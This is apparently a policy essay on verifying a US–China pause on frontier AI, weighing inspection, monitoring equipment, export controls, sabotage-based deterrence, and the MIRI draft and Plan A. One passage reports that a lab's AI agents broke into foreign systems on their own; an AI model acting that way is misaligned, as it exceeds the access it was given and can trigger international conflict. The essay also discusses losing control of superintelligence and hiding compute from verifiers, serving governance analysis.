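China's record on inspection and arms control is mixed. It admits international inspectors to its chemical plants, and in 2022, under commercial pressure, it let American inspectors see the audit files of Chinese companies. But it has refused to join nuclear arms limits with the United States and Russia, arguing that the countries with by far the largest arsenals should reduce them first. The United States has more AI chips, so China could make the same argument and demand more chips or deeper American cuts before it accepts a freeze.

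That demand would be difficult to meet. In Gan's example of a two-country pause, the agreement is unworkable from the start if the follower has as much compute as the leader, unless monitoring becomes much cheaper. The concession that might persuade China to accept limits could therefore make those limits harder to enforce.

### What would Washington accept?

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). That rules out a worldwide AI regulator while he is president, but an agreement between two states doesn't need one. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites without any international agency. Trump's phrase "the two of us" fits a two-state agreement better than the UN process that China prefers, so the two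 governments might disagree about who should inspect before they discussed what the inspectors could see.

The administration also regards the American lead as protection. Bessent said in November that American labs had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes this will not want Chinese engineers reading American training code. A freeze is also unattractive to a government that expects its lead to grow.

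Some American politicians want much stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. A future administration with that view would value inspection of Chinese labs much more, because it would already plan to restrain American labs and want to know that China was doing the same.

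If American policy changes, both governments would probably accept declarations of chips and large data centers first. Declarations reveal less than a lab visit, and both countries already have some of the information.

### If China cheated and American companies obeyed

Two sceptics, Dodge and Hochberg, expect that China would cheat on an agreement while American companies complied. Their worry is well founded. An American engineer who learned of a forbidden project could tell a journalist or a senator, and the company might face an investigation within weeks. A Chinese engineer who did the same would risk prosecution under China's secrecy laws. So if both governments broke the agreement, the American violation would probably be discovered first.

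The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then relied on a treaty without inspectors, which the Soviet Union broke by secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme.

The best reply to the sceptics is that China can run a secret project with or without an agreement, and without one it can also run an open project with all its chips. Under an agreement, the United States would lose whatever work its own labs stopped, so the sceptics need to show that China could gain more from a hidden project during the American pause than it would lose by closing its open labs. They can make that case fairly easily for algorithmic research, which needs few chips, but it is weaker for frontier training runs, where a verifier has much more to find.

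American compliance isn't guaranteed either. OpenAI, for example, has given outside evaluators less access than it promised. A Chinese negotiator could also fear that Washington would classify a military AI project and cite national security to keep inspectors out. Each side has reason to think the other could cheat more easily, so an agreement based on trust would satisfy neither side.

### Should the equipment come first?

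In an Oxford-led study, Harack and colleagues argue that many agreements would become verifiable after a few years of serious work on monitoring equipment. Governments can do this work before they agree on anything, because the same traffic recorder could help verify a cap on training, a ban on certain biological data or a rule not yet proposed. Equipment that shows only whether a rule was kept would also require less trust than inspectors who can read everything.

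But the few years needed to build the equipment begin only when somebody pays for the work. A state may also invest less in equipment it never expects to use, and its rival may suspect any device the state designed alone. Even perfect monitoring of declared data centers would miss small experiments and hidden clusters. So the argument for building the equipment is stronger than the one for waiting until it is finished.

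In July 2026, staff of AI companies asked for verification tools in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their request matters because the tools would monitor their work, and their employers own the data centers where engineers could test prototypes. But the letter doesn't commit the companies to host the tests, and the AI statements from the Washington and Shenzhen summits don't mention any money for verification equipment.

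### Should the labs open their doors now?

AI Frontiers, by contrast, argues that people with access to a whole lab could verify a slowdown today, without waiting for new chips and devices. Inspectors could also follow up a suspicion, which a power meter can't do. If governments came to believe that a catastrophe might be months away, this kind of inspection might be the only method that could start in time.

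The difficulty is political. Equipment that protects secrets takes longer to build but requires fewer concessions from the host country. Whole-lab inspection could begin quickly, but only if both governments gave up almost all secrecy at once, and neither has shown any sign of doing so. The United States took more than five years after signing the chemical weapons treaty to pass the law implementing it, although industry supported inspection and inspectors were allowed to see much less than AI Frontiers proposes.

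A serious accident could make both governments more willing to accept inspection. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and helped bring about the 1963 test ban within a year. But that ban did not need inspectors, and frightened governments might again choose the agreement they can sign most quickly.

### Could threats replace inspection?

Some strategists prefer measures that don't need the other side's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by attacking data centers. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage its project.

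The proposal needs no foreign inspectors and no Senate vote. It also fits how great powers already behave, since they spy on each other's technology and prepare cyberattacks in peacetime. Export controls would support it by limiting the number of chips a rival could use to race for the lead.

A government still has to find a project before it can sabotage one. A small research team with a few chips would escape notice for the same reasons that a verifier would miss it. Without inspectors, the government would also know less about which data centers matter, and it might attack an ordinary cloud provider by mistake.

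Sabotage is also more likely to delay a programme than to end it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on a bomb. An attack on a data center in China or the United States would also risk war between nuclear powers.

AI accidents make such threats more dangerous. If a lab's agents break into foreign systems on their own, as OpenAI's did, a government that expects sabotage may mistake the accident for an attack. Deterrence would therefore need the incident channel at least as much as an inspection treaty would.

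Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since written that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence far more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's description of his November essay. Deterrence between states doesn't remove that danger, because threatening a rival might keep it from taking a decisive lead but would not make either country's models safer.

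### Chips as leverage

Export controls can take effect without Chinese cooperation, which is their main advantage over inspection. They also give Washington something to offer. It could, for example, sell more advanced chips to Chinese data centers that admit inspectors and allow location checks. China would get chips that it can't yet make in sufficient quantity, and the United States would learn where they were and something about how they were used.

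That offer is losing value. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, as China tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the same month that the company had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China.

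Trump wants to sell China only older chips and said he would accept selling it none. He also acknowledged the drawback, telling reporters that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ. Strict controls may keep China's total compute lower for some years, but they also push it towards chips that foreign sales records don't cover. An administration that wanted inspection would do better to make the offer while Chinese labs still have a reason to accept it.

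### The MIRI draft and Plan A

Both of the most detailed proposals for a US–China agreement start from large declared data centers, but they tolerate different amounts of cheating.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Both countries would stop training new frontier models, end research towards superintelligence, and put nearly all their AI chips in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models. Because American companies are ahead, they would give up more valuable projects, while China would lose its chance to overtake them. The restrictions would have no fixed end date and would last until developers could proceed safely.

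A technical body set up by the coalition would do the monitoring and could inspect suspected sites. Members would also share what their intelligence agencies found. They would normally begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions against a violator. As a last resort, they could sabotage the violator's project, seize its chips or destroy them by force, even in a country that had never joined the coalition.

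Scher and colleagues believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now. They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and the 2026 summits support that assessment.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also proposes a pause by the two countries. Its supporters think states could declare all but about 1 percent of AI-relevant compute, so they worry mainly about how large a hidden project would be compared with the declared ones.

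The same leak would be a serious failure under the MIRI draft. One percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch's count is about 200,000. A project that acquired a tenth of those, or 20,000 chips, could perform the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours if each chip matched an H100. It would still have far less compute than a developer with a million chips. Plan A could still work with a hidden project of that size as long as the declared projects stayed ahead, but MIRI's draft could not, because its supporters fear what a single project might create.

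The two approaches also imply different responses to a violation. In Gan's analysis, which draws on Plan A's estimates, the threat of restarting the race deters a breakout. MIRI's researchers think a race could kill everyone, so by their reasoning a restart would make matters worse, which is why their draft relies on sanctions and force. But each country may doubt that the other would bomb a data center on its soil over a training run.

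Neither approach can work if a government learns of a violation and then does nothing. A president would have to show foreign governments, Congress and the public enough evidence to justify sanctions or a new race, and the rival would deny the violation. Both countries therefore have a reason to agree early on what evidence would count. Their engineers could start with the incident channel. They could choose a harmless break-in staged in a test environment and agree on which logs would show that it was an accident.
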